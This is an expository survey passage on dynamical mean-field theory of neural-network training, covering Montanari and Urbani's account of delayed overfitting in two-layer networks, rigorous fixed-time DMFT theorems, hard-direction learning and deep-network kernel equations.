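The network and the target are those of Berthier and colleagues: the output f(x) is an average over m neurons, each multiplied by its second-layer weight a_i, and the target depends on the input only through one direction w*. The first-layer vectors w_i again have length one, and the inputs are again Gaussian with equal variance in all d directions. But there are now only P training examples, and their answers contain noise:

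y = g(w* · x) + ε,

where ε has standard deviation τ. (In earlier sections τ was a time lag or a rescaled clock.) Montanari and Urbani first take P and d to infinity together, and then m, keeping the ratio

α = P/(md)

fixed. The network has about md weights, so α = 0.3 means 3.3 weights per example. Widening the network at fixed α also means adding examples, which affects how one should read the results.

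The loss here is half the average squared error, so a network that has learned g perfectly has a test loss of τ²/2, the noise floor. Gradient flow is

dθ/dt = −(P/d) ∇L_train = −αm ∇L_train,

where θ stands for all the weights. The factor m cancels the 1/m in front of the output, so a weight can change by order one in a time of order one. Every timescale below depends on this choice of unit. A step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η advances t by η/(αm). If η does not depend on m, then t = 1 takes of order m steps and t = m takes of order m² steps. If η grows in proportion to m, the numbers of steps are of order 1 and m. The ratio between the two is m either way.

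### A Gaussian version of the network

Mathematicians have proved that DMFT equations hold for networks of this kind, but the equations do not reduce to a closed set for C and R, so Montanari and Urbani made an approximation. For each training example, the error y − f(x) is a random function of the weights, and they replaced it with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. For any given weights, the test loss stays the same because it depends only on the mean and covariance. The train loss changes, so the approximation needs to be checked against real networks.

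The covariance involves two functions. With σ_k and g_k for the Hermite coefficients of the activation and the target, as in the previous section, and no constant component in either, they are

h(q) = Σ_k σ_k² q^k, ĝ(z) = Σ_k σ_k g_k z^k.

The covariance between the outputs of two neurons with overlap q is h(q), and the covariance between the target and a neuron with alignment z = w · w* is ĝ(z).

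If all the second-layer weights start at the same value and the first-layer weights start in random directions, the neurons remain statistically identical. Six functions then describe the training: the common second-layer weight a(t), the common alignment z(t), the correlation and response functions C_1 and R_1 of a single neuron, and the corresponding functions C_2 and R_2 for two different neurons. The equation for a is

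da/dt = α ∫_0^t R_Δ(t,s) [ĝ(z(t)) − a(s) H(t,s)] ds + α ∫_0^t C_Δ(t,s) a(s) S(t,s) ds,

H = (1/m) h(C_1) + (1 − 1/m) h(C_2),

S = (1/m) h′(C_1) R_1 + (1 − 1/m) h′(C_2) R_2.

As in regression, C_Δ and R_Δ are the correlation and response functions of the training errors, and half of C_Δ(t,t) is the train loss. The first integral adjusts a to fit the target. The second comes from reusing the examples. Earlier errors have already moved the neurons, so the neurons' outputs are correlated with the errors that remain. R_2 is of order 1/m, so S is too, and this second term affects a wide network noticeably only after a long time.

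The network width m is an ordinary parameter in the equations. Montanari and Urbani solved the equations numerically, step by step, for increasing values of m. They also used singular perturbation theory to derive the large-m limit, and checked each assumed scaling against both the equations and the numerical solutions.

### Why fitting noise needs large weights

The simplest case has no target, so the answers are pure noise. The best prediction is then zero, and any drop in the train loss below τ²/2 is overfitting.

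Peter Bartlett showed in 1996 that the size of a network's weights can matter more for generalisation than their number. The argument here is short. Over P examples, the average of ε σ(w · x) for a single neuron can reach at most about cτ√(d/P), even with the best possible choice of w, where c is a constant that depends on the activation. The network's output is an average over neurons, each multiplied by a, so the average of εf is at most caτ√(d/P). A perfect fit has f = ε on every example, which makes that average τ². Therefore

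a ≥ (τ/c) √(P/d) = (τ/c) √(αm).

In terms of the weight scale γ = a/√m, fitting the noise requires γ of at least τ√α/c, whatever the width.

Another short calculation shows how fast γ can grow. Multiplying the gradient-flow equation for each a_i by a_i and summing over the neurons gives

d(γ²)/dt = (2α/m) ⟨Δf⟩,

where Δ = y − f and the angle brackets denote an average over the training examples. If the second-layer weights are unequal, γ² means Σ a_i²/m². Since (y − f)f can never exceed y²/4,

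γ(t)² ≤ γ(0)² + (α/2) ⟨y²⟩ t/m.

If γ starts close to zero, it cannot reach order one before t is of order m. By Bartlett's argument, the network therefore cannot fit a substantial part of the noise before then. Neither step uses DMFT or the Gaussian approximation. This bound covers only the fitting of noise. Montanari and Urbani also prove a bound on the whole gap between train and test loss, but it guarantees a small gap for a shorter time.

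### The interpolation threshold

How large γ must be to fit the training data in practice depends on the solutions gradient flow reaches. Montanari and Urbani froze the second-layer weights at γ√m, trained only the first layer, and calculated the train loss e_∞(γ) at late times. The interpolation threshold γ* is the smallest γ at which e_∞ is zero. For pure noise, γ* is proportional to τ, and it increases with α because more examples per weight are harder to fit.

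They located the threshold from how training slows near it. For a fixed γ, they calculated the time the train loss takes to fall to 10^(−7) τ², which diverges roughly as (α* − α)^(−2) as α approaches a critical value α*. Fitting this formula gives α*, and inverting the relation between α* and γ gives γ*.

This threshold is for an algorithm, and weights that fit the data may exist at a smaller γ, just as the spherical spin glass has states with lower energy than the dynamics reach. By analogy with such models, Montanari and Urbani expect that gradient flow will not find better weights in time polynomial in P.

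### Pure noise from large and small starting weights

The course of training depends on whether a starts at γ_0√m, with γ_0 fixed, or at a value independent of m. The table lists what happens on each timescale when the labels are pure noise.

| Time | Large start: a(0) = γ_0√m | Small start: a(0) fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/m | The network removes the linear part of its random initial output | Almost no change |
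| 1 | The first layer fits as much noise as γ_0 allows | Almost no change |
| √m | No further change | The neurons turn and a grows by order one, but the train loss stays near τ²/2 |
| m | If γ_0 < γ*, γ grows to about γ* and the train loss falls to zero | γ grows from near zero to about γ* and the train loss falls to zero |

With a large initialization, the network initially outputs a random function of order one. Each first-layer vector moves by only about 1/√m, but these small moves bring the sum of the vectors close to zero, which cancels the linear part of the output. For γ_0 = τ = 1 and h(q) = 0.3q + 0.5q², the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.75. Over times of order one, the first-layer vectors then turn by a substantial angle and the network begins to fit the noise. If γ_0 is above γ*, the train loss reaches zero at this stage and the second-layer weights hardly move.

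With a small initialization, the noise pulls on each neuron with a strength of only order a/√m, so a neuron takes a time of order √m to turn through a substantial angle. Under the DMFT equations, each neuron then follows the gradient flow of a spherical spin glass whose energy has covariance d[h(q) − σ_1² q], on a clock that advances at the rate τa√(α/m). The linear part of h drops out because the neurons cancel it collectively. Each neuron moves through this rugged landscape toward directions in which its output happens to match the noise.

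The energy E per dimension that this spin glass approaches at late times determines how fast the weights grow:

a(t) ≈ |E| τ√α t/√m, so γ(t) ≈ |E| τ√α t/m.

If the nonlinear part of h contains a single degree k, then E = −2σ_k √((k−1)/k). For k = 3 and σ_3² = 1/2, this gives the p-spin model's threshold of −1.155 described earlier. The formula is unproved for gradient flow when k ≥ 3, and no formula is known for mixtures of degrees.

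One of the cases that Montanari and Urbani solved numerically has h(q) = 0.9q + q³/6, α = 0.3 and τ = 0.6, which gives E = −0.67 and γ ≈ 0.22 t/m. The numerical solution followed this straight line over times of order √m. The linear growth cannot continue indefinitely, because in this example it would violate the general bound on γ² after t = 1.1m. By then a is of order √m, the network is fitting noise, and the remaining errors are smaller, so the weights change more slowly.

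### Everything else relaxes while γ creeps up

Over times of order m, the second-layer weights are the slow variable and the first layer is fast, as in the toy system used earlier to illustrate matching. While γ increases slightly, the first layer has ample time to settle. Physicists call such a process adiabatic. At each moment the train loss should then be the one that the network would reach if γ were frozen at its current value:

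L_train(t) ≈ e_∞(γ(t)).

One can combine this with the growth equation. If the settled first-layer weights change smoothly with γ, then ⟨Δf⟩ = −γ e_∞′(γ), and

dγ/dt = −(α/m) e_∞′(γ).

The weight scale γ thus follows gradient flow on the relaxed train loss, viewed as a function of γ, at a speed of order 1/m. For small γ, this loss is approximately τ²/2 − |E|τγ/√α, which reproduces the growth rate above. Growth stops at γ*, where the loss reaches zero.

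Montanari and Urbani tested the adiabatic relation by plotting the train loss against γ, rather than against time, for networks of several widths. When γ started large but below the threshold, the train loss first dropped almost vertically, because the first layer settles before γ moves, and then followed the curve of losses for frozen weights down to zero. When γ started small, the train loss approached the same curve from the other end. Plots of γ against t/m for different widths coincided.

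They leave open whether the relation is exact as m goes to infinity. For small starting weights they write it with an approximate sign, and they say only that γ ends close to γ*. The relation may not be exact because the calculation with frozen weights starts the first layer in random directions, while in training the first layer reaches each γ after a long history. The behavior of spin glasses that mix interactions of several orders can depend on such a history, and the landscape here is of this type whenever the activation has more than one nonlinear component.

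If the relation holds, training has a bias toward small weights. When a network starts below γ*, its weights stop growing once they are just large enough to fit the data, whereas a network that starts above γ* fits the data before its weights can change, so they stay larger. These larger weights raise the test loss on pure noise, because the nonlinear part of the network's output adds ½γ² Σ_(k≥2) σ_k² to the noise floor.

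### Learning a direction before the noise

With a target to learn and small starting weights, a and z change substantially in a time of order one. For large m, the memory terms in the DMFT equations vanish over such times, which leaves

da/dt = α [ĝ(z) − a h(z²)],

dz/dt = αa (1 − z²) [ĝ′(z) − a z h′(z²)].

These are the equations of Berthier and colleagues for identical neurons whose two layers learn at the same rate, with time multiplied by α. Train and test loss are equal:

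L = ½ [τ² + Σ_k (g_k − a σ_k z^k)²].

As before, the target needs a linear component for the neurons to start moving. If the target depends on two or more directions of the input, the time the network needs to find some of them may grow as log d. Montanari and Urbani leave that case for future work, though they expect the overall picture to be the same.

When the target function is the activation itself, so that g_k = σ_k, the equations converge to a = z = 1 and the loss converges to the noise floor. With h(q) = 0.9q + 0.5q², α = 0.3, τ = 0.3 and a(0) = 1, the loss starts at 0.745 and falls to 0.059 by t = 5, compared with a floor of 0.045. At late times the excess over the floor falls slowly, as 1/t², because the restoring force on a neuron's direction is very weak near perfect alignment.

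At times much longer than 1 but much shorter than m, the train loss falls slowly, and the gap between it and the test loss grows but remains small.

### Where the learning equations break down

The equations for a and z are the leading terms of an expansion in 1/m. The next term in the expansion for a includes the effect of reused data, and Montanari and Urbani find that it grows in proportion to time:

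a(t) ≈ a_mf + a_* t/m,

where a_mf is the value that the learning equations approach and a_* is a constant. The correction is tiny at t = 1. At t of order m it is as large as a_mf, and the expansion is no longer valid.

From about this time, the second-layer weights in their numerical solutions grow to order √m, while the alignment z shrinks to order 1/√m. The train loss falls to zero, and the test loss rises far above the noise floor. They call this feature unlearning because the network loses the direction it had learned.

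The loss of alignment follows from the size of the weights. The degree-k component of the network's output along w* is aσ_k z^k. If a is of order √m and z of order 1/√m, the linear component aσ_1 z can still be correct, but the quadratic one is of order 1/√m and the higher ones are smaller still. The network has become a linear predictor with an added random function that fits the training errors. Its test loss is

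L_test = ½ [τ² + Σ_(k≥2) g_k² + γ² Σ_(k≥2) σ_k²],

and in the example above this equals 0.295 + 0.25γ². The threshold also rises, because the network has to memorise the nonlinear part of the target as if it were noise. In place of τ, the formula for γ* now contains

√(τ² + Σ_(k≥2) g_k²),

which is 0.77 in the example instead of 0.3. From the cases that Montanari and Urbani solved with this h and α, one can infer that γ* lies between 0.3 and 1. The final test loss is therefore between 0.32 and 0.55, or 7 to 12 times the noise floor.

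The transition from the learned state to this final state is the least certain part of the theory. The correction a_* t/m shows that the learning equations fail at a time of order m, but at that rate a would reach order √m only after a time of order m^(3/2). Noise makes a grow faster when the neurons are unaligned, at the rate of order 1/√m found for pure noise, so the neurons would have to lose their alignment before this faster growth could begin. Montanari and Urbani expect the whole process to take a time of order m, but they could not determine from their numerical solutions how long the rise in a lasts once it begins.

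There seems to be an obstacle to this passage in very wide networks. All neurons in the symmetric solution share the same a and z, so fitting both the linear and the quadratic component of the example requires az = 1 and az² = 1, and so a = 1. At a = 2 the test loss is at least 0.083 for any z. As m grows at fixed a, the train loss approaches the test loss, and gradient flow never raises the train loss. A sufficiently wide network whose train loss has fallen close to 0.045 therefore cannot reach a = 2, let alone √m.

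At moderate widths, the network can fit enough noise to offset the lost signal, which is consistent with the growth in the numerical solutions. If the neurons differ, some could stay aligned with w* while others fit the noise, so overfitting might not erase the learned direction as completely. The lower limit on the overfitting time comes from the general bound on γ², so it does not depend on these effects.

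### Starting with large weights

A network that starts with a(0) = γ_0√m mostly skips feature learning. Montanari and Urbani call this a lazy initialisation, although the first-layer weights eventually move by order one. The network fits the linear component of the target in a time of order 1/m. In the example with γ_0 = 1, this lowers the loss from 1.445 to 0.545.

Over times of order one, the first-layer weights move only in directions perpendicular to w*. The test loss stays at 0.545 while the train loss falls to zero, because γ_0 is above the threshold. A network with a small initialization reaches a test loss near 0.045 on the same data.

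If γ_0 is below the threshold, the train loss first levels off above zero, and γ grows over times of order m, as it does for pure noise. The test loss then rises from its plateau as the train loss falls to zero. Montanari and Urbani show this for the same h and α, with much noisier labels (τ = 2.5) and γ_0 = 1.

With a large initialization, networks of moderate width often had a lower test loss in the DMFT solutions than infinitely wide ones, although theories of lazy training usually treat infinite width as the best case. At finite width the alignment is about 1/(γ_0√m) in this example, so the network learns roughly that fraction of the quadratic component, or a tenth of it for γ_0 = 1 and m = 100. The test loss therefore approaches its infinite-width value from below, and the difference shrinks as 1/√m. When the activation and target had no quadratic component, the test loss approached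 the limit from above, and the difference shrank as 1/m. Earlier experiments on real networks had found that wider lazy networks can do worse, but had no theoretical explanation. Montanari and Urbani base their explanation on numerical solutions for a few choices of h and leave a calculation of the finite-width corrections to future work.

### Comparison with simulations

Several of the results above come from solving the DMFT equations numerically at finite m, so agreement between those solutions and the large-m formulas tests only the analysis of the equations. Montanari and Urbani tested the equations themselves by simulating the Gaussian model with 4 neurons, 100 inputs and 150 examples, averaging over 10,000 draws of the random functions.

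To test the Gaussian approximation separately, they trained real two-layer networks with SGD, for example with d = 200, α = 0.3 and τ = 0.3, which amounts to 60 examples per neuron. They report that the theory captures the behaviour of real networks well. This supports replacing the errors with Gaussian functions when the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction and the answers depend on the inputs through a single direction. These experiments do not test the theory on inputs with a realistic spectrum, where the slow modes of the data would add further timescales.

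For structured data and small starting weights, the evidence that overfitting occurs at times of order m comes from DMFT solutions at different widths. When Montanari and Urbani plotted γ against t/m, the curves for these widths appeared to fall on a single curve that ended near γ*. The gap between test and train loss, plotted against γ, also approached the curve for frozen second-layer weights. Because the solutions cover a limited range of widths, they cannot rule out a different power of m, or the obstacle described above, at much larger widths.

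The theory uses gradient flow, so it leaves out the effects of large steps, which Montanari and Urbani defer to future work. They note that the equations could also include weight decay. This would be useful because weight decay opposes the growth of γ that overfitting depends on.

### When to stop, and the role of width

In this model, the best time to stop training is after the network has learned the features and before t is of order m. For a wide network this interval is long, and the exact stopping time within it hardly matters. Training until the train loss reaches zero is a poor choice. Stopping early keeps γ too small for the network to fit noise in any direction. Early stopping has long had a similar justification in linear models, where it keeps the weights from fitting the noisy directions of the data.

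At fixed α, the interval lengthens in proportion to m, so wider networks start overfitting later. The number of examples also grows with width when α is fixed, so the effect of more data needs to be separated from the effect of more weights. More weights alone might be expected to make overfitting start earlier, because the network can use them to fit noise.

The clock αt makes this easier. On this clock the learning equations contain neither α nor m, so learning takes a time of order one. The square of the second-layer weights grows at the rate 2⟨Δf⟩, which also has no explicit factor of m. To fit the noise, the weights have to reach a size of about τ√(P/d), so overfitting begins at

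αt ~ P/d,

apart from a factor that may depend on α. The delay relative to learning is therefore set by the number of examples per input dimension. With 200 inputs and 6,000 examples, it is of order 30 for a network with 100 neurons, and by this estimate about the same for one with 200. Doubling the number of examples along with the width doubles it. Width by itself does not postpone overfitting, although it does not hasten it either, which is still surprising for a network with many more weights than examples. In the abstract of their latest version, from October 2025, Montanari and Urbani state explicitly that the separation of timescales requires a large number of examples per input dimension as well as a large width.

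*A scenario for learning in overparametrized neural networks* (2025), a summary from IPhT, the French theoretical-physics institute where Urbani works, presents the result as a robust mechanism that explains why huge networks work. That is reasonable for networks that stop training before their weights grow large enough to fit noise. But some networks fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well, whereas a network in this model has lost most of its ability to predict well by the time it fits such data perfectly.

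## How far into training the equations hold

Montanari and Urbani's explanation of delayed overfitting depends on how solutions of the DMFT equations behave at times of order m. Like most late-time results so far, it is a calculation and not a theorem. Nearly all existing theorems fix a time T and then let the numbers of inputs and examples go to infinity. They show that the equations describe any sufficiently large system up to time T, but they usually don't specify how large the system has to be, and they don't cover times that grow with the system.

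### Theorems for fixed times

Celentano, Cheng and Montanari (2021), in *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data*, proved a theorem of this kind for flows of the form

dW/dt = −(d/P) Xᵀ ℓ(XW; z).

The P rows of X are the training inputs, the m columns of W are the neurons' weight vectors, and z is the label noise. For each example, the function ℓ gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the m numbers w_i · x. A teacher can be included as extra columns of W that stay fixed during training.

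The theorem assumes that:

- the entries of X are independent, with mean zero, equal variance and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's;
- P and d grow at a fixed ratio, while m stays fixed;
- the starting weights and the noise are independent of X;
- ℓ and its derivative are Lipschitz, meaning that they change at a bounded rate.

Under these conditions the DMFT equations have exactly one solution. Up to time T, the distribution of the d weight paths converges to the distribution of the typical path in that solution. The limit is the same for every distribution of the entries of X that meets the first condition, including non-Gaussian ones.

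The Lipschitz condition excludes some familiar cases, including the activation max(0, x), whose slope jumps at zero, and phase retrieval with the square loss, whose gradient grows as the cube of the weights. In Celentano and colleagues' example networks, only the first layer is trained, but overfitting in Montanari and Urbani's account depends on the growth of the second layer.

The proof divides time into small steps and rewrites each step in terms of approximate message passing, a family of algorithms with a correction that cancels the memory. The behavior of these algorithms in high dimension was already known. The proof then shrinks the steps to zero. Because the argument treats discrete steps before taking this limit, gradient descent with a fixed step size η also has its own exact equations in discrete time. In both cases, the theorem covers runs of about T/η multiplications by the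 data matrix, a number that stays fixed as d grows.

Celentano and colleagues also estimate how large the DMFT terms are when examples are plentiful. The noise on a typical weight is of order √(d/P), and the memory terms are of order d/P. With 100 examples per input dimension, the noise is about 0.1 and the memory terms are about 0.01.

Gerbelot, Troiani and colleagues proved the discrete-time equations directly in *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods*. Their theorem covers SGD, two kinds of momentum and gradient descent with thermal noise, for any fixed number of steps. It requires the batch to be a fixed fraction of the training set and the inputs to be Gaussian, though the inputs may be correlated as long as no direction has a diverging variance. At each step, the proof splits the data matrix into the part that earlier steps have used, which produces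 the memory, and an independent remainder, which produces the noise. If every step has fresh data, the first part contributes no memory, and in this case even a simulation with only 100 inputs and 50 examples matched the theory almost perfectly.

Fan, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical mean-field analysis of adaptive Langevin diffusions*, treated linear regression with thermal noise, an extra nonlinear force on each weight, and a parameter in that force that adapts as the weights change. Their result again holds for a fixed time. Celentano and colleagues had defined the response function R by an equation, without proving that it measures a response. In their second theorem, Fan and colleagues proved that R is the limit of the average effect of a push on a single weight, as physicists had assumed.

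That proof made part of the cavity argument rigorous. *Rigorous Asymptotics for First-Order Algorithms Through the Dynamical Cavity Method* (2026) makes the whole derivation rigorous, and does so for any algorithm that alternates between multiplying by a random matrix or its transpose and applying a function to each coordinate. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (2026) adds a continuous-time model of SGD in which each example's contribution to the gradient fluctuates as white noise.

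Diagonal linear networks need a separate theorem because their equation multiplies the force on a weight by roughly the size of the weight, and the product violates the Lipschitz condition. The theorem in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* therefore cuts off very large weights. The times of the steps and the grokking transition in these networks depend on the starting scale s and the weight decay but not on d, so a fixed T can include them for any given s. Only the simple formulas for very small or very large s need a further limit.

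The restriction to fixed times is more serious for scaling laws. In the random-feature model, model size N and dataset size P limit the loss only at times of order N^b and P^b. If N and P go to infinity while t stays fixed, only the loss curve for unlimited model size and data remains. A theorem that holds only at fixed times could therefore at most confirm the power law in time. Confirming the laws for model size and data, and the rule for dividing a compute budget, would require a theorem that covers times growing with N and P.

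### Growing and infinite times

One way to study late times is to take t to infinity in the DMFT equations. Celentano and colleagues proved that if the solution settles exponentially fast, its end point satisfies a small set of equations that don't involve time. For convex losses, these equations describe the weights that minimise the train loss. The solution settles this fast if the loss is strongly convex and there are more examples than input dimensions, or if the loss is convex and there is weight decay. Celentano and colleagues leave open when else it does.

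The proof uses exponential decay to control the memory integrals, so it does not cover several of the cases in earlier sections. In regression with as many samples as weights, the response decays only as τ^(−1/2), and ageing systems never settle.

Chen and Shen (2025), in *Learning single index model with gradient descent*, extended the result to some non-convex problems by choosing a better starting point. They start from the leading eigenvector of

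Σ_μ 𝒯(y_μ) x_μ x_μᵀ,

where 𝒯 is a fixed function of the labels. With enough examples, this vector is already partly aligned with the target direction. Suppose that after a fixed number of steps the weights enter a region where the train loss curves upwards in every direction, and then stay there. The DMFT solution then converges exponentially, and its limit describes where gradient descent ends. Chen and Shen verified this for noiseless phase retrieval with a penalty added to the loss. A companion paper (2025) to Fan's, with the same main title, studies infinite times in regression when thermal noise brings the weights to equilibrium quickly, so that C and R come to depend almost only on the lag.

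Another approach is to let the number of steps grow with d. Han (2025), in *Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent*, did this for a single neuron when examples far outnumber inputs. Gradient descent then stays close to the path it would follow with unlimited Gaussian data, which two numbers per step are enough to calculate. Apart from logarithms, the distance between the two paths after t steps is at most

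M_t / √(min(d, P/d)).

In general M_t can grow exponentially, so the guarantee lasts for a small multiple of log d steps. With 10,000 inputs and 10,000 examples per input, the bound starts at 0.01 and passes 1 after seven steps if M_t doubles at every step. Han notes that no general guarantee can last much longer, since non-convex gradient descent may diverge soon afterwards. If gradient descent converges instead, the guarantee can last until convergence.

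This result does not help explain overfitting, because it applies when examples are so plentiful that the weights remain almost independent of each one and the memory terms vanish. When the ratio of examples to inputs is fixed, the memory terms matter, and Han describes the long-time validity of DMFT as an open problem.

### What is proved about the delay of overfitting

Montanari and Urbani proved two results about their two-layer network without using the Gaussian approximation. Both assume that the second-layer weights start at a size a_0 independent of the width m, and that the activation and the target are suitably bounded and smooth.

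The first result limits how fast the second-layer weights can grow. The rate da_i/dt is α times the average, over the training examples, of the neuron's output times the error. Under gradient flow the train loss never rises, so this rate stays bounded and

|a_i(t)| ≤ a_0 + a_1 t,

where a_1 depends on α, the noise, a_0 and the activation. By Bartlett's argument, the size of these weights controls how far the train and test losses can separate. With high probability,

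L_test(t) − L_train(t) ≤ C (a_0 + a_1 t)²/√m.

The gap therefore stays small as long as t is much less than m^(1/4).

This bound can probably be improved. The energy argument in the previous section shows that the average size of the second-layer weights grows at most as √t. Putting that into the same formula would make the gap at most of order t/√m, which is small until t approaches √m. That time is still shorter than the predicted m.

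The second result is that the real network follows the equations for a and z without memory terms up to a time of (c_0 log m)^(1/3), where c_0 does not depend on m or d. Until then, the error in the test loss is at most of order m^ε (1/√m + 1/√d), for any ε > 0. A worst-case estimate would produce this cube root. A small deviation can grow at a rate of order a², so if a grows in proportion to t, the deviation can grow as e^(ct³). Keeping this factor below m^ε limits t³ to a multiple of log m.

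With all constants set to one, the times compare as follows:

| Result | Status | Time | m = 1,000 | m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network follows the learning equations | Proved | (log m)^(1/3) | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| The gap between train and test loss stays small | Proved | m^(1/4) | 5.6 | 32 |
| Overfitting begins | Calculated | m | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The time in the first row is barely long enough for learning. In the previous section's example, the loss approached the noise floor at about t = 5. With c_0 = 1, the theorem would cover that time only for a network with about 10^54 neurons.

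Both theorems are consistent with the predicted separation of timescales, but they establish only one part of it, that overfitting cannot come early in a wide network. Neither shows that overfitting comes at a time of order m, that the train loss reaches zero, or that the network loses the direction it had learned. Those claims come from the DMFT equations and from simulations.

### Gaussian inputs and Gaussian errors

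In DMFT, assuming Gaussian inputs is very different from assuming Gaussian errors, and is often harmless. As long as the entries of X are independent, Celentano's theorem gives the same limit for coin flips as for Gaussian numbers. Han proved something similar for longer runs, including phase retrieval from a random start, but there P has to be much larger than d². With fewer examples, Han's simulations suggested that the distribution of the inputs can affect the outcome. Assuming independence is less realistic than assuming Gaussian entries, since neighbouring pixels in an image are strongly correlated.

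Montanari and Urbani's Gaussian errors are a stronger assumption. Consider the quadratic part of a neuron's output, which is proportional to

(w · x)² − 1 = Σ_ij (x_i x_j − δ_ij) w_i w_j,

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. For a real example, the d numbers in x fix all d² coefficients in this sum. The Gaussian version draws the coefficients independently of one another. This leaves the test loss unchanged, but gradient flow chooses its weights after seeing the examples, and it may find it easier or harder to fit one kind of random function than the other.

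The approximation is hard to avoid because the exact equations follow the joint path of m non-Gaussian numbers for every example, which makes the large-m limit hard to analyse. Montanari and Urbani expect the same separation of timescales in the original model, and the two theorems above rule out early overfitting there. Only the simulations described earlier support the values of the interpolation threshold γ* and the final test loss.

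### Directions that take log d steps

A randomly chosen neuron in d dimensions has an alignment of about 1/√d with any given direction. If the alignment grows as e^(rt), it becomes noticeable after a time of about

t = log(d)/(2r).

For d = 10,000 and r = 1, this wait is only 4.6, so it hardly matters in practice. It matters a great deal for the theorems, because if d goes to infinity at a fixed time, the starting alignment is zero and stays zero. The DMFT equations then predict that the network never learns a direction that a real network would learn quite soon.

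Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, identify which directions have this problem and what DMFT can still predict about them. They train the first layer of a two-layer network by gradient descent on the full training set, at a fixed ratio P/d. The target depends on a few directions of the input. A set of these directions is hard if the input's components along it average to zero even when the label and the components along the other relevant directions are known. For instance, if the target is a generic symmetric function of two components z_1 and z_2, swapping them leaves the label unchanged, so the label carries no information about the sign of z_1 − z_2. The direction of z_1 − z_2 is therefore hard, while that of z_1 + z_2 is easy.

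Earlier work had shown that, under suitable conditions, a network learns the easy directions in a fixed number of steps. Montanari and Wang used the discrete-time DMFT equations to prove that the weights are still asymptotically perpendicular to the hard directions after any fixed number of steps.

The same equations give the joint distribution of the weights and the outputs at that point, which is enough to calculate the spectrum of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the train loss. Montanari and Wang proved that when P/d exceeds a threshold δ(t), the Hessian after t steps has a negative eigenvalue separate from the rest, and its eigenvector is partly aligned with the hard directions. The train loss curves downwards along this eigenvector, so a tiny alignment should grow exponentially.

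They therefore predict that the network learns the hard directions in on the order of log d steps if P/d is above the limit of δ(t) at large t. The Hessian calculation is rigorous, but the argument connecting it to training on the longer timescale is heuristic.

The main test was noiseless phase retrieval with a single neuron, a smooth activation called GeLU, and the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The predicted threshold is about 6.0 examples per input, and simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 inputs and 60 runs per setting agreed well with it. The best spectral method needs 0.5 examples per input. Starting gradient descent from the output of that method, instead of at random, reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of about five. The threshold is therefore a limit of gradient descent from a random start, since the data contain enough information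 well below it.

The same mechanism produces a form of grokking. With 5,000 inputs and 17.5 examples per input, the train loss fell first while the test loss stayed near its starting value. The neuron then aligned with the target direction, and the two losses met at around 0.6. Unlike the grokking in diagonal networks, this does not require weight decay. Nearer the threshold, the negative eigenvalue is closer to the rest of the spectrum, and the test loss drops later.

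For hard directions, equations that are valid only for a fixed number of steps can predict whether learning will happen later, but they cannot describe that learning. No comparable calculation exists for overfitting at times of order m, where the train and test losses separate gradually and there may be no single unstable direction to look for.

### Deep networks

All the results above concern networks with one or two layers. Huang and Deng point out that theories based on the distribution of neurons become numerically high-dimensional in deep networks. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) derives DMFT equations for any depth. It takes the width to infinity while keeping the number of examples P and the training time fixed. The randomness comes from the initial weights, and the data can be arbitrary.

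For training example μ, let h_μ^ℓ(t) be the input to a typical neuron in layer ℓ, and let g_μ^ℓ(t) be the derivative of the network's output with respect to it, suitably scaled. Each layer has two kernels:

Φ^ℓ_μν(t,t') = ⟨σ(h_μ^ℓ(t)) σ(h_ν^ℓ(t'))⟩, G^ℓ_μν(t,t') = ⟨g_μ^ℓ(t) g_ν^ℓ(t')⟩.

The feature kernel Φ measures how similarly the layer represents two examples. The gradient kernel G measures how similarly their outputs depend on the layer. With σ′ for the slope of the activation and Δ_ν for the error on example ν, the typical neuron obeys

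h_μ^ℓ(t) = u_μ^ℓ(t) + κ Σ_ν ∫_0^t [A^(ℓ−1)_μν(t,s) + Δ_ν(s) Φ^(ℓ−1)_μν(t,s)] g_ν^ℓ(s) ds,

g_μ^ℓ(t) = σ′(h_μ^ℓ(t)) z_μ^ℓ(t),

z_μ^ℓ(t) = v_μ^ℓ(t) + κ Σ_ν ∫_0^t [B^ℓ_μν(t,s) + Δ_ν(s) G^(ℓ+1)_μν(t,s)] σ(h_ν^ℓ(s)) ds.

The noises u^ℓ and v^ℓ are Gaussian, with covariances Φ^(ℓ−1) and G^(ℓ+1) respectively. The noise u^ℓ comes from the layer below, which supplies the neuron's inputs, and v^ℓ comes from the layer above, which supplies its gradients.

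The terms containing Δ_ν add up the weight changes made during training. A and B are response functions, which arise because the network uses each initial weight matrix both to compute its outputs and, transposed, to compute its gradients. In the path integral, averaging over such a matrix gives three factors. Two set the covariances of the noises, and the third links the two uses of the matrix and produces A and B. If the gradients passed through an independent random matrix instead, the third factor would be absent. The memory term in the first cavity derivation disappeared for the same reason when the couplings in the two directions were independent.

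The errors follow from the kernels. With time measured so that the gradient is a sum over examples,

dΔ_μ/dt = −Σ_ν K_μν(t) Δ_ν(t), K_μν(t) = Σ_ℓ G^(ℓ+1)_μν(t,t) Φ^ℓ_μν(t,t).

K is the NTK, which now changes with time. The sum starts at ℓ = 0, where Φ^0 is the normalised scalar product of two inputs. It ends at the readout layer, where the gradient kernel equals 1. A test example is included as an additional index μ, which is updated but does not contribute to any updates.

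The feature-learning strength κ multiplies every term except the noise. In the lazy limit, κ = 0, each h therefore keeps its initial Gaussian value. With the feature-learning scaling of the output and the learning rate, features move by an amount of order κ at any network width.

These equations avoid the problem of unrealistic inputs because the actual training set enters through Φ^0. However, every hidden layer needs four functions (Φ, G, A and B), each with (PT)² entries for P examples and T time steps. With 100 examples and 100 steps, each function has 10^8 entries and takes up 0.8 gigabytes.

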